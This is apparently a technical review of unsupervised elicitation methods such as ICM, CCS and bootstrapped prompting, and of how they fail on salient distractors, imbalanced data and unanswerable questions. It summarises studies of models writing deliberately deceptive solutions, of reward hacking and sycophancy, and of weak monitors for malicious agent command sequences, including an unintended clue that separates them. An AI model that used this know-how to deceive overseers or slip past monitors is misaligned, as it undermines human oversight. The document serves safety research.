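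Suppose two questions each have three possible answers, a, b and c. The model assigns a joint probability of 0.30 to each of the answer pairs aa and bb, 0.15 to each of ab and ba, 0.10 to cc, and 0 to every other pair.

| Answers | Joint probability | Coherence (log₂) | Probability of each answer given the other | Mutual predictability (log₂) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| aa or bb | 0.30 | −1.74 | 0.67 | −1.17 |
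| ab or ba | 0.15 | −2.74 | 0.33 | −3.17 |
| cc | 0.10 | −3.32 | 1.00 | 0 |

Coherence favours aa or bb. Mutual predictability favours cc, the least probable pair in the table, because c never occurs without the other c. For two answers,

mutual predictability = χ(y) + log₂ [P(y₁, y₂) / (P(y₁) P(y₂))]

The second term, pointwise mutual information, is high when two answers occur together more often than they would if they were independent. It favors rare answers that tend to occur together. The example also violates the condition of Theorem 4.2, because a Gibbs sampler that starts at cc can never leave it.

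A similar problem occurs in practice with masked language models, which predict a hidden word from the text on both sides. Kauf and Ivanova (2023), in *A Better Way to Do Masked Language Model Scoring*, found that pseudo-likelihood gives inflated scores to words that the model splits into several tokens. When one token is hidden, the word's other tokens make it easy to guess, even if the whole word is improbable. Hiding the word's later tokens as well gave better scores.

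ICM's comparison datasets may have the same weakness. Suppose that, given the other examples, the model assigns "A is better than B" a probability of 0.8 and is certain that "B is better than A" has the opposite label. The coherence penalty is then 0.32 bits for labelling the pair correctly and 2.32 bits for labelling it the wrong way round. Under mutual predictability, the penalty is zero for both labellings, because each label follows with certainty from its partner. The wrong labelling would lower the score only by making other examples harder to predict. The fold-based version avoids this by keeping linked items in the same fold.

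For unlinked items, the two scores should usually agree once the prompt contains many examples, because a few more would hardly change the predictions. Coherence also takes much less compute to calculate, because a single pass over one prompt gives the probability of every label given the earlier ones.

When ICM relabels an example, it picks the most probable label given the other labels. That label also gives the whole set the highest joint probability, so this step, which ICM shares with bootstrapping, increases coherence as Qiu and colleagues define it. This may be why bootstrapping works well without calculating mutual predictability.

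### What the accuracy theorem guarantees

The argument that coherent answers are likely to be correct comes from learning theory. A very flexible model can match any set of labelled examples and still be wrong about everything else. A common remedy is to subtract a complexity penalty from the model's accuracy on those examples. Qiu and colleagues use description length as the penalty, and their Theorem 5.5 concerns which probability distribution P should define that length.

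With N labelled examples, and leaving out a factor that approaches 1, the theorem states that with probability 1 − δ

accuracy ≥ E_Q[accuracy] − √(2 log₂(1/δ) / N) − √(2 / (N log₂(1/δ))) · (H(Q) + KL(Q‖P))

Here Q is any distribution over complete sets of answers, E_Q is the average over it and H(Q) is its entropy. KL(Q‖P) is the average number of extra bits needed to describe answers from Q using P instead of Q. If Q is the process that generates correct answers, the guarantee is best when P is as close to that process as possible. Qiu and colleagues conclude that a pretrained model is the natural choice for P. The printed theorem gives H(Q) the opposite sign from the one its proof implies, but this doesn't affect which P is best.

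The theorem therefore identifies the best model to use for the penalty, but it doesn't show that the resulting answers are accurate. Qiu and colleagues point out that a method with the best worst-case guarantee can still perform worse than others on typical problems, and that they haven't compared their penalty with others. The theorem also requires log₂(1/δ) to be much larger than the description length, so it covers only the very worst outcomes.

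A related result, Proposition 5.4, shows how weak the guarantees can be. If the correct answers take L bits to describe, then with probability 1 − δ

accuracy ≥ 1 − √((4L + 2 log₂ e + 2 log₂(1/δ)) / N)

For 1,000 True/False claims whose correct labels each have a probability of 0.9, L is 152. At 95% confidence, the proposition guarantees more than 50% accuracy only with about 2,500 labelled draws from those claims. If each correct label had a probability of 0.99, about 280 draws would be enough. ICM uses no labelled examples, so the proposition doesn't guarantee any level of accuracy for it.

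### The step to no labels

Qiu and colleagues bridge this gap by treating the model's pretraining data as the labelled examples. Let B be those examples and A the answers to the new questions. Then

log P(A | B) = log P(A) + log P(B | A) − log P(B)

The last term is fixed, so the new answers that best fit a pretrained model are those that have a short description and also help to predict the pretraining data. This resembles the earlier procedure, which balanced description length against accuracy on labelled examples.

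Conjecture 5.9 states that the two procedures become equivalent as the data grow, if the number of new questions is about

(c² / 4r) × the number of pretraining examples

where c is the loss in bits per error on the pretraining examples and r is the average number of bits per new answer. The supporting argument assumes, without proof, that the loss is roughly proportional to the number of errors and that the averages settle down as the number of questions grows. Qiu and colleagues describe the argument as heuristic and say that none of their other results depend on it.

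The argument linking coherence to correctness also assumes that pretraining text behaves like a sample of correct answers, but a base model learns what people write, including mistakes, fiction and jokes. Labelling every claim True can also have a shorter description than the correct labels, and the theory doesn't cover the consistency rules that ICM uses to exclude such labellings.

### Whether the order of examples matters

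The equation between coherence and joint probability holds only if the order of the questions makes no difference:

p(y₁) · p(y₂ | y₁) = p(y₂) · p(y₁ | y₂)

Exact Bayesian inference satisfies this rule, but language models satisfy it only approximately. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested one consequence of the rule. If a model generates extra examples and then uses them to predict the next item, its prediction should stay the same on average, because it has learned nothing new. In experiments with simple synthetic data, they found violations in Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Predictions were stable over short sequences but drifted over longer ones.

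The theory probably doesn't explain all of the benefit of self-labelling. If a model satisfied the rule exactly, showing it examples labelled with its own sampled answers would not change the average probability it gives to the right answer. Any gain would have to come from favouring the more probable answers. Yet Shrivastava and colleagues found that even randomly labelled examples improve accuracy a lot on most tasks, probably because they show the model the format, an effect that the theory leaves out.

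The violations may still be small enough for the theory to be a useful approximation. In *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025) treat them as a measurable loss in predictive accuracy rather than a refutation of the theory. They found that models' predictions were closer to exact Bayesian predictions than to the predictions of a method that only fits the observed data. In *Order Matters* (2025), accuracy varied with the order of the examples, with a standard deviation of 1 to 4 percentage points depending on the model.

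The approximation should suit ICM, whose labels are single words, better than methods that generate reasoning. *Many-Shot CoT-ICL* (2026) reports that as examples are added, their order matters less if the answers contain no reasoning, but more if they do. Gadetsky and colleagues reduce the effect of order by averaging the joint probability over random selections and orders of the examples.

### The experiments

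Qiu and colleagues tested their search on grade-school mathematics problems from GSM8K, with the 1-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 3.2. Each run used 100 problems and 40 rounds. In every round, they kept a random share of the current solutions as examples and had the model solve the rest again. They repeated the search with 100 random seeds and reported two sets of runs. The table shows average accuracy in per cent before and after the search.

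| Share kept as examples | First set, same problems | Second set, same problems | Second set, 200 new problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 24.9 → 35.6 | 23.3 → 44.9 | 30.5 → 38.1 |
| 85% | 24.9 → 27.7 | 23.3 → 40.4 | 30.5 → 40.0 |

Accuracy rose in every case, including on problems that were never part of the search. But the gains on the same problems differ greatly between the two sets, although Qiu and colleagues describe the setup as the same and don't explain the difference. The model's developer reports 44.4% on GSM8K, so the search may mainly have recovered accuracy that a better prompt would also give.

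The experiment also used a sampling method that Theorem 4.2 doesn't cover. In early trials, pure Gibbs sampling sometimes collapsed onto a narrow set of poor answers. Qiu and colleagues prevented this by drawing from an equal mixture of predictions based on the current examples and predictions based on the initial ones.

A second experiment tested whether coherence can expose deception. GPT-5 wrote honest solutions, and solutions meant to be wrong but convincing, to groups of about five related problems in applied mathematics. A model with only 0.6 billion parameters gave the deceptive solutions higher probabilities when it scored each one separately. But the honest solutions scored higher on pointwise mutual information, which measures how much the solutions in a group help predict one another.

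The result is encouraging for ICM, whose score includes this quantity, but it supports the theory less strongly. Coherence is the sum of the separate log probabilities and the mutual information. The log probabilities favoured the deceptive solutions, the mutual information favoured the honest ones, and Qiu and colleagues don't report which effect was larger. Honest solutions to related problems may also predict one another only because they use the same standard methods.

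The third experiment compared base, chat and reasoning versions of Qwen3 as the model that measures coherence. Qiu and colleagues took eight other models' answers to open research questions and checked whether the more coherent answers came from models with higher ratings on LMArena, a site where people vote on responses. As the measuring model grew, the agreement between coherence and ratings improved most for base models and least for chat models. This fits the advice to use a pretrained model, but eight models are very few, and people vote for the answers they prefer, which may not be the true ones.

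### When the base model has learned a common error

The theory doesn't require the truth to be the most probable answer to every question, because a set of true answers can still be more probable as a whole than a set of false ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that careful writers produced 30% of a base model's training text and answer any question correctly 95% of the time. The other writers produced 70% and repeat a popular misconception 80% of the time. The table shows the joint probability of two sets of answers, assuming that one writer answers all the questions.

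| Questions | All correct | All misconceptions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.425 | 0.575 |
| 2 | 0.299 | 0.449 |
| 5 | 0.232 | 0.229 |
| 10 | 0.180 | 0.075 |

On any single question, the misconception is more probable than the correct answer, but with five or more questions, the correct set is more probable. Careful writers are rarer but more consistent, and consistency matters more with each added question. ICM's score gives less weight to how common each kind of writer is. That tendency also made ICM choose cc, but here it helps, because the correct set scores higher once there are three questions.

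If the two rates of consistency were swapped, maximizing coherence would select the misconceptions, however many questions there were. It favours the most uniform body of answers, which could come from a textbook or from a conspiracy theory whose followers all repeat the same claims. Qiu and colleagues reply that new observations have almost always exposed the incoherence of wrong ideologies in history. But ICM's search adds no observations to what the base model has already learned.

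The questions also have to be connected. If the answer to one doesn't help predict the answer to another, the most coherent set is just the most probable answer to each, including any misconceptions. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) describes the same limit in reinforcement learning where a model rewards itself. Theories that treat each problem separately predict that training strengthens the initial majority answer, whether it is right or wrong. In *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026), training of this kind improved a model at first, then rapidly made it worse as its labels became less accurate. Performance stabilised when the researchers excluded the wrong labels, which required knowing the correct ones.

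Wen and colleagues report that ICM reaches 90.9% accuracy on TruthfulQA, which is some evidence that coherent labels can be correct, although Shrivastava and colleagues dispute that the search there used no golden labels. The misconceptions in TruthfulQA are also well known, and a base model's training data probably includes many texts that correct them. For an error that nobody has yet corrected in writing, the model would have no consistent body of correct answers to draw on.

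## Conditions under which the method fails

ICM's search can work as designed and still produce wrong labels, because the labels that fit together best may follow a concept the developer didn't intend. This problem is separate from the collapse of simpler methods on large training sets, the failed attempts to reproduce ICM, and ICM's weaker results on mathematics and code.

### Poems about the sun

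Wen and colleagues designed one task so that ICM could not solve it. They imagined a developer who likes poems about the sun. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote pairs of poems, and the researchers kept only pairs in which exactly one poem contained the word "sun". The golden label always marked that poem as better, but the task description contained only the question of which poem was better. With the 70-billion-parameter Llama, ICM did no better than random guessing.

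Llama can tell whether a poem mentions the sun, but the concept isn't salient here because nothing in the data or the description indicates that "better" means "mentions the sun". Salience is how readily a model picks out a concept as the one the labels are about. If the claim to be labelled had been "Poem A mentions the sun", the task would probably have been easy for the same model.

Mutual predictability can't single out the preference for sun poems. Labels that mark every sun poem as better would be easy to predict once the prompt held enough examples, but so would labels that mark every sun poem as worse, or that mark the longer poem or the rhyming one as better. ICM has to choose among these patterns using the model's own concept of a good poem, which has nothing to do with the sun.

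Any method without labels has this limit, and a developer who can describe the preference can often avoid it. A more serious failure occurs when the description names the right concept but the generated labels still follow a different one.

### An earlier objection to CCS

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, showed that CCS can fail this way. They proved that any way of sorting questions into two groups can satisfy both terms of the CCS loss, which reward probabilities that add up to 1 and are far from 0.5. Let h be 1 for the questions in one group and 0 for the rest. A probe with p(yes) = h and p(no) = 1 − h has the following loss:

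consistency = [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = 0

confidence = [the smaller of h and 1 − h]² = 0

A probe can reach the lowest possible CCS loss by tracking any yes-or-no property of the questions, even whether a question has an even number of letters. The loss therefore doesn't favor truth over other features, and the outcome depends on which feature is most prominent in the activations. The proof doesn't show that CCS would find a probe for an arbitrary property, and a linear probe may be unable to represent most of these properties.

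Farquhar and colleagues used CCS and two other unsupervised methods to classify film reviews as positive or negative from the activations of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model. When they randomly added "Banana" or "Shed" to the end of each prompt, accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, which is chance. Instead, many of the CCS probes perfectly separated the Banana prompts from the Shed prompts.

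When a more realistic version of the prompt introduced Alice, an expert on film reviews, and gave her opinion of each review, the probes predicted her opinion instead of the reviewer's. In another experiment, the prompt showed Alice naming the wrong topic whenever a text was about a company, because she disliked capitalism, but it didn't include her answer for the text in question. Almost half of the CCS probes then gave the wrong topic for company texts but did well on other topics. The other two methods still gave mostly right answers.

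Farquhar and colleagues expected later methods to have the same weakness. A model can predict internet text better if it represents what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe. Each of these sets of beliefs can be about as consistent as the truth, so more consistency rules may not exclude them.

Wen and colleagues accept the objection to CCS and reply that ICM addresses it with mutual predictability. They are partly right, because most arbitrary groupings follow no pattern that a model could recognise. Their labels are therefore hard to predict from one another, and ICM would score them low. The task description and the words True and False also favour the intended concept.

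But the reply doesn't cover features that are easy to recognise. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model gives each label a probability of 0.99 when the labels follow Alice's opinion and 0.90 when they follow the reviews. For 100 reviews, P(D) is −1.0 for Alice's labels and −10.5 for the correct ones, and neither set breaks a rule. ICM would therefore score Alice's labels higher. Wen and colleagues didn't test ICM on data with such a distraction.

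### Tests under harder conditions

Canavan and colleagues argue that earlier benchmarks made unsupervised elicitation look better than it is. In those benchmarks, no feature was more salient than truth, correct and incorrect items were about equally common, and every item had a definite answer. Canavan and colleagues built datasets that lacked each of these properties and tested a range of methods on them with Llama 3.1 base models. Shrivastava and colleagues say their own results came from idealized conditions.

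They ran bootstrapped prompting instead of ICM. They also tested CCS and a principal component analysis (PCA) probe, which uses the direction in which the activations vary most. For easy-to-hard generalization, they trained a probe on a much easier task, using labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger, and applied it to the hard task.

As in the original CCS experiments, the researchers used golden labels to decide which end of each unsupervised probe meant True.

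### Features more salient than truth

The first dataset paired a correct and an incorrect solution to each GSM8K problem, and the model judged whether the first solution was more correct than the second. Canavan and colleagues added a feature to one of the two solutions, chosen at random.

| Added feature | What changed | Effect on accuracy for most methods |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | The prompt said that a professor had given the same answer | Fell by more than 10 points |
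| Punctuation | The solution had extra exclamation marks, question marks and full stops | Stayed within 5 points |
| Tense | The solution was in the past or future tense | Stayed within 2 points |

Canavan and colleagues call the first feature sycophancy, although it tests deference to an expert more than flattery of the user. They suggest it did the most damage because it was the most salient. They had no measure of salience apart from the damage, so this explanation is hard to test, and a developer couldn't use it to predict which features in a new dataset will cause trouble.

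In this dataset the professor was right only half the time. A model trained on golden labels could learn to ignore the professor, but an unsupervised method has no way to find out that the professor is unreliable. Trusting the professor is still reasonable without that information, since a judge who couldn't follow the arithmetic would usually do well to accept an expert's answer. The method would have the same difficulty with any question on which the experts are wrong, which is where better judgement than theirs would be most useful.

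The second dataset, LIAR, contains political statements from the fact-checking website PolitiFact. Each has one label for factual correctness and another for political leaning, and the two are uncorrelated. When the prompt was about whether a statement was left-wing, every method produced labels that agreed more with political leaning than with factual correctness. When the prompt was about factual correctness, every method except ensembles of PCA probes still produced labels that agreed more with political leaning.

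The labels in this experiment followed a different concept from the one the prompt named, so a user who read them would see a clear pattern and might mistake it for competence. The small, 8-billion-parameter model may not have known whether many of the statements were true, but lack of knowledge alone would have produced nearly random labels.

Bootstrapping could strengthen such a pattern with each round. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that zero-shot labels match the facts 55% of the time and political leaning 70% of the time. When these labels become examples in a prompt, they fit political leaning better than they fit the facts, so the model may follow political leaning more closely in the next round.

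Bootstrapped prompting did better on Civil Comments, a dataset of comments from news sites. When the prompt asked whether a comment was sexually explicit, every method except bootstrapped prompting produced labels that matched toxicity about as well as sexual explicitness, or better. Bootstrapped prompting, the method most like ICM, therefore followed the prompt on this dataset but not on the other.

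### Unbalanced training sets

Many safety applications involve looking for rare events. For example, nearly all of an AI agent's actions may be harmless, and a developer without labels can't know how many are harmful.

Canavan and colleagues measured performance on unbalanced data with the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a method scores a randomly chosen positive item higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Random scores give 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The AUROC depends only on the ranking, so a badly placed threshold between True and False doesn't lower it.

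In theory, probes should fail on unbalanced data. If every claim in the training set is false, each "Yes" text is false and each "No" text is true. CCS subtracts the average activation for each word, which should then remove information about truth along with information about the word.

The results on GSM8K only partly confirmed this. When all the training solutions were correct, CCS and PCA did much worse than with balanced data. When all of them were incorrect, both did about as well or better, which surprised Canavan and colleagues. This may be because incorrect solutions vary more than correct ones, from small slips to obvious nonsense, which would give a probe some information about correctness.

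The other test was closer to a real application. The model judged sequences of ten computer commands from an earlier study, Ctrl-Z. In the safe sequences, GPT-4o mini tried to complete an assigned task. In the malicious ones, it also downloaded and ran a harmless stand-in for malware while appearing to work on the task. Safe sequences made up 50%, 99% or 100% of the training set.

When 99% or 100% of the training examples were safe, no method that learned from them scored above 0.75. Easy-to-hard generalization doesn't use that training set, so the imbalance couldn't affect it. It scored 0.87 with the 70-billion-parameter Llama but only 0.67 with the smaller one.

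The usefulness of a monitor with an AUROC of 0.75 depends on how rare attacks are. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 sequences are malicious, and that the monitor's scores for malicious and safe sequences follow bell curves of equal width. At an AUROC of 0.75, a monitor that caught half of the attacks would also flag about 1,700 safe sequences. At 0.87, it would flag about 550.

Imbalance was only one cause of the low scores. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026), a blog version of the study, reports that performance was already low on the balanced data, where features such as length were more salient than safety. The prompts also contained formatting markers from chat models, which a base model has not learned to use. However, a weaker model had written at least one command in 58% of the safe sequences and in none of the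 malicious ones. This unintended clue could let a method partly tell them apart without detecting malice.

Class imbalance isn't a problem for ICM with comparisons, because a dataset that contains every pair in both orders has equal numbers of True and False claims. It could be a severe problem with separate items, such as sequences to be labelled as safe or as attacks. If 99% of the sequences are safe, labelling all of them safe is 99% accurate, and the labels are very easy to predict from one another. No consistency rule connects one sequence to another, so the search would probably settle on these labels and miss every attack.

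Shrivastava and colleagues' version of bootstrapping puts equal numbers of True and False examples in each prompt to avoid identical labels, but this leads to many wrong labels when one class is rare. A batch of 512 sequences that is 99% safe contains about five malicious ones. If the next prompt has 64 examples labeled "malicious", at least about 59 of those labels are wrong.

### Questions without an answer

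Some claims have no correct label, or none that the model could know. Ideally a method would give such claims intermediate scores. To test this, Canavan and colleagues mixed GSM8K solutions with political claims about what ought to happen, such as that the law should treat the right to bear arms as a basic part of personal liberty. They measured relative confidence with this formula:

relative confidence = ½ Var(G) / [½ Var(G) + ½ Var(P) + ¼ (m_G − m_P)²]

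G is the set of scores for the mathematics solutions, and P is the set for the political claims. Var is the variance, a measure of how widely the scores spread, and m_G and m_P are the averages of G and P. Suppose half of the mathematics solutions score 2 and half score −2, so Var(G) is 4. Relative confidence is 100% if every political claim scores 0, and 50% if the political claims also split evenly between 2 and −2. It is 18% if every political claim scores 6, because the method has then mainly learned to tell politics from mathematics.

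Some methods reached an AUROC above 0.8 on the mathematics solutions, but no method without golden labels had a relative confidence of 60% or more. CCS mostly separated the mathematics solutions from the political claims. Bootstrapped prompting ranked the mathematics solutions well but marked all the politically liberal answers correct. A probe trained with golden labels, and with a target of 0.5 for the political claims, did well on both measures, so the activations contained the information needed.

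Canavan and colleagues acknowledge that the test is artificial. Political claims look nothing like arithmetic, and a real dataset would rarely mix the two. The result for bootstrapped prompting is more worrying, because this kind of mislabelling doesn't depend on the mixture. Once a prompt labels several liberal claims True, it is easy to predict the same label for the next one.

ICM's score would reward the same outcome, because a uniform political stance scores much better than uncertainty. ICM also has no third label for claims without an answer. Canavan and colleagues marked the political claims "indeterminate" in the golden labels they used to prompt the model. Giving ICM this option would require another safeguard, because the labels would also be easy to predict if every claim were labelled "indeterminate".

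### Two partial remedies

Canavan and colleagues tried two ways to make the methods more reliable. The first was ensembling, which combines many probes in the hope that some respond to truth even if the most salient feature is something else. They used 128 or 256 probes, with either random directions or the leading PCA directions. One version added the probes one at a time and reversed any probe that disagreed with the ensemble so far on at least half the examples.

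Ensembles of PCA probes were the only methods whose labels followed factual accuracy more than political leaning on LIAR, but they did not avoid the more salient feature on Civil Comments. A weakness of combining probes by agreement is that if most of them respond to the same distracting feature, the ensemble will too.

The second remedy was to add labelled examples from an easier task, where people can supply reliable labels. One version trained a probe on the CCS loss for the hard task and on golden labels for the easy one. Another used the easy task, number comparisons, to weight the probes in an ensemble. A probe with an AUROC of 0.9 on the easy task received about 20 times the weight of one with 0.6. The weighting could exclude probes that respond to an irrelevant feature, but only if that feature doesn't also help on the easy task.

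Both remedies helped with some distractions, but neither worked reliably across the three challenges. Canavan and colleagues also tried an existing correction that groups similar activations and normalises each group separately, but it made little difference when the professor's answer was in the prompt. They suggest that developers could use rough zero-shot labels to rebalance a training set, but warn that salient features or unanswerable questions could distort those labels too.

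Adding easy labels looks like the more promising of the two for ICM. A developer could include a few reliably labelled easy examples in every prompt and prevent the search from changing their labels. The method would no longer be fully unsupervised, but such labels cost little. No published experiment appears to have tested this.

### How well the results apply to ICM

Most of the methods that Canavan and colleagues tested were probes, which use the model differently from ICM. They also did not test fine-tuning, which Wen and colleagues used to get their main results. The results for bootstrapped prompting are the most relevant, because both it and ICM choose labels by having the base model continue a prompt containing examples it has already labelled.

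ICM's extra components seem unlikely to solve the problem. A label set that always agrees with the professor breaks no consistency rule and scores well on mutual predictability. A search that tests every change could still produce different labels from bootstrapping, so an experiment is needed to check.

Part of that experiment would take little compute, because it requires no search and only one run of the model per label. Researchers could take a few hundred LIAR statements and calculate P(D) twice, once with the labels for factual correctness and once with those for political leaning, using a prompt about factual correctness both times. If the political labels scored higher, ICM's score itself would favour the wrong concept, and a better search would make the results worse.

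One participant in the discussion of Wen and colleagues' announcement raised the case that matters most for safety, in which a model knows very well what people want to hear but believes something else is true. The professor test is a simple version of this case. Golden labels leaked into ICM's search on TruthfulQA, so that benchmark does not serve as another.

### Errors that are consistent

Shrivastava and colleagues see no strong reason to expect simple unsupervised techniques to bring out superhuman knowledge, because some human beliefs are consistent, salient and wrong. Two later studies examined what happens to consistent errors during training, but neither used ICM.

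In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained small models from scratch on math problems that each appeared once with a correct solution and once with an error. When the errors were random, the largest main model (86 million parameters) gave the correct solution 59.0% of the total probability it assigned to the correct and possible incorrect solutions. When a single false rule produced all the errors for a type of problem, this share was between 43.5% and 48.8% at every model size. Differences in length explain most of the shortfall from 50%, so the models had essentially no preference for the truth.

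These models are tiny, and half the text was wrong by design. With one other false rule, the correct solution came out somewhat ahead. Still, the study suggests that predicting text doesn't by itself teach a model to prefer a true system over a false one that is equally common and regular. A method that relies on the base model's preferences would then have no way to correct the error.

In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) tested seven other ways of training a model to agree with itself. They fine-tuned open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters to misbehave in one of four ways, which gave 108 flawed models. They then measured whether each method made the misbehavior more or less common.

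The outcome depended on the fault. The two methods that worked best against reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) reduced it in 80% of runs. Sycophancy, which here meant confirming a user's wrong answer to a greatest common divisor problem, usually got worse. It fell in only 12% to 42% of runs, depending on the method. These percentages don't measure how large the changes were.

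Africa and Mani explain one mechanism with a simple theorem. Suppose 30% of a model's answers are misaligned, and a method keeps the highest-scoring of three answers. The chosen answer is misaligned 66% of the time if misaligned answers always score higher, and 3% of the time if they always score lower. However, further experiments showed that much of the reduction in less stable faults came simply from fine-tuning the models on their own outputs, and that choosing among answers was not the main cause of most improvements. Selection and revision contributed to the rise in sycophancy.

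These models were deliberately trained to have their faults, whereas ICM normally starts from a base model. But the pattern fits the results with the professor's answers. Agreeing with people is a stable and coherent behavior, so a method that rewards coherence may reinforce it.

### Failures that nobody notices

Canavan and colleagues warn that unsupervised elicitation can fail silently. Developers need it most when they have no trustworthy labels, but without such labels they can't measure its accuracy. For example, a company might use it to detect AI systems breaking the law in ways that people would miss. If the labels reflect how suspicious an action looks rather than whether it is illegal, the company may not find out until after it has missed a serious violation.

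ICM's score may be higher for labels that follow the wrong concept than for the correct ones, so it would not reveal the error. Checking a sample by hand helps only when people can judge the items. If the labels follow what an expert would say instead of what is true, they may look accurate in ordinary cases, since experts are usually right, and be wrong only where the expert is mistaken.

A high score on GSM8K or a standard preference dataset is weak evidence that the method is reliable, because those benchmarks lack the conditions that cause it to fail. Canavan and colleagues advise researchers to evaluate new methods on datasets that have the difficulties of the most important applications, either the ones in their paper or new ones. They add that a method could pass all these tests and still fail on a difficulty that nobody has thought of. They did not study models that deliberately misreport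 what they know.

One reader of the post by Shrivastava and colleagues worried that developers would do the minimum, such as adding training data about one known distraction until the latest benchmark improved, and leave the general weakness in place.

Some checks work without golden labels. Farquhar and colleagues recommend changing the prompt in a way that shouldn't affect the verdicts and seeing whether they change with it. For ICM, a developer could add a professor's opinion to randomly chosen items, run the search again and count how many labels now agree with the professor. This would expose a dependence on expert opinion, but such checks only cover cues that the developer thinks to test.

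Another reader of the ICM announcement, who was replicating the method, had the model explain its labelling after every hundred calls. These explanations might reveal early in the search that the labels follow an unexpected concept, such as political leaning. But an explanation can cite truthfulness because the prompt uses that word, even when the labels follow something else, so a developer would still need to compare the explanation with the labels.
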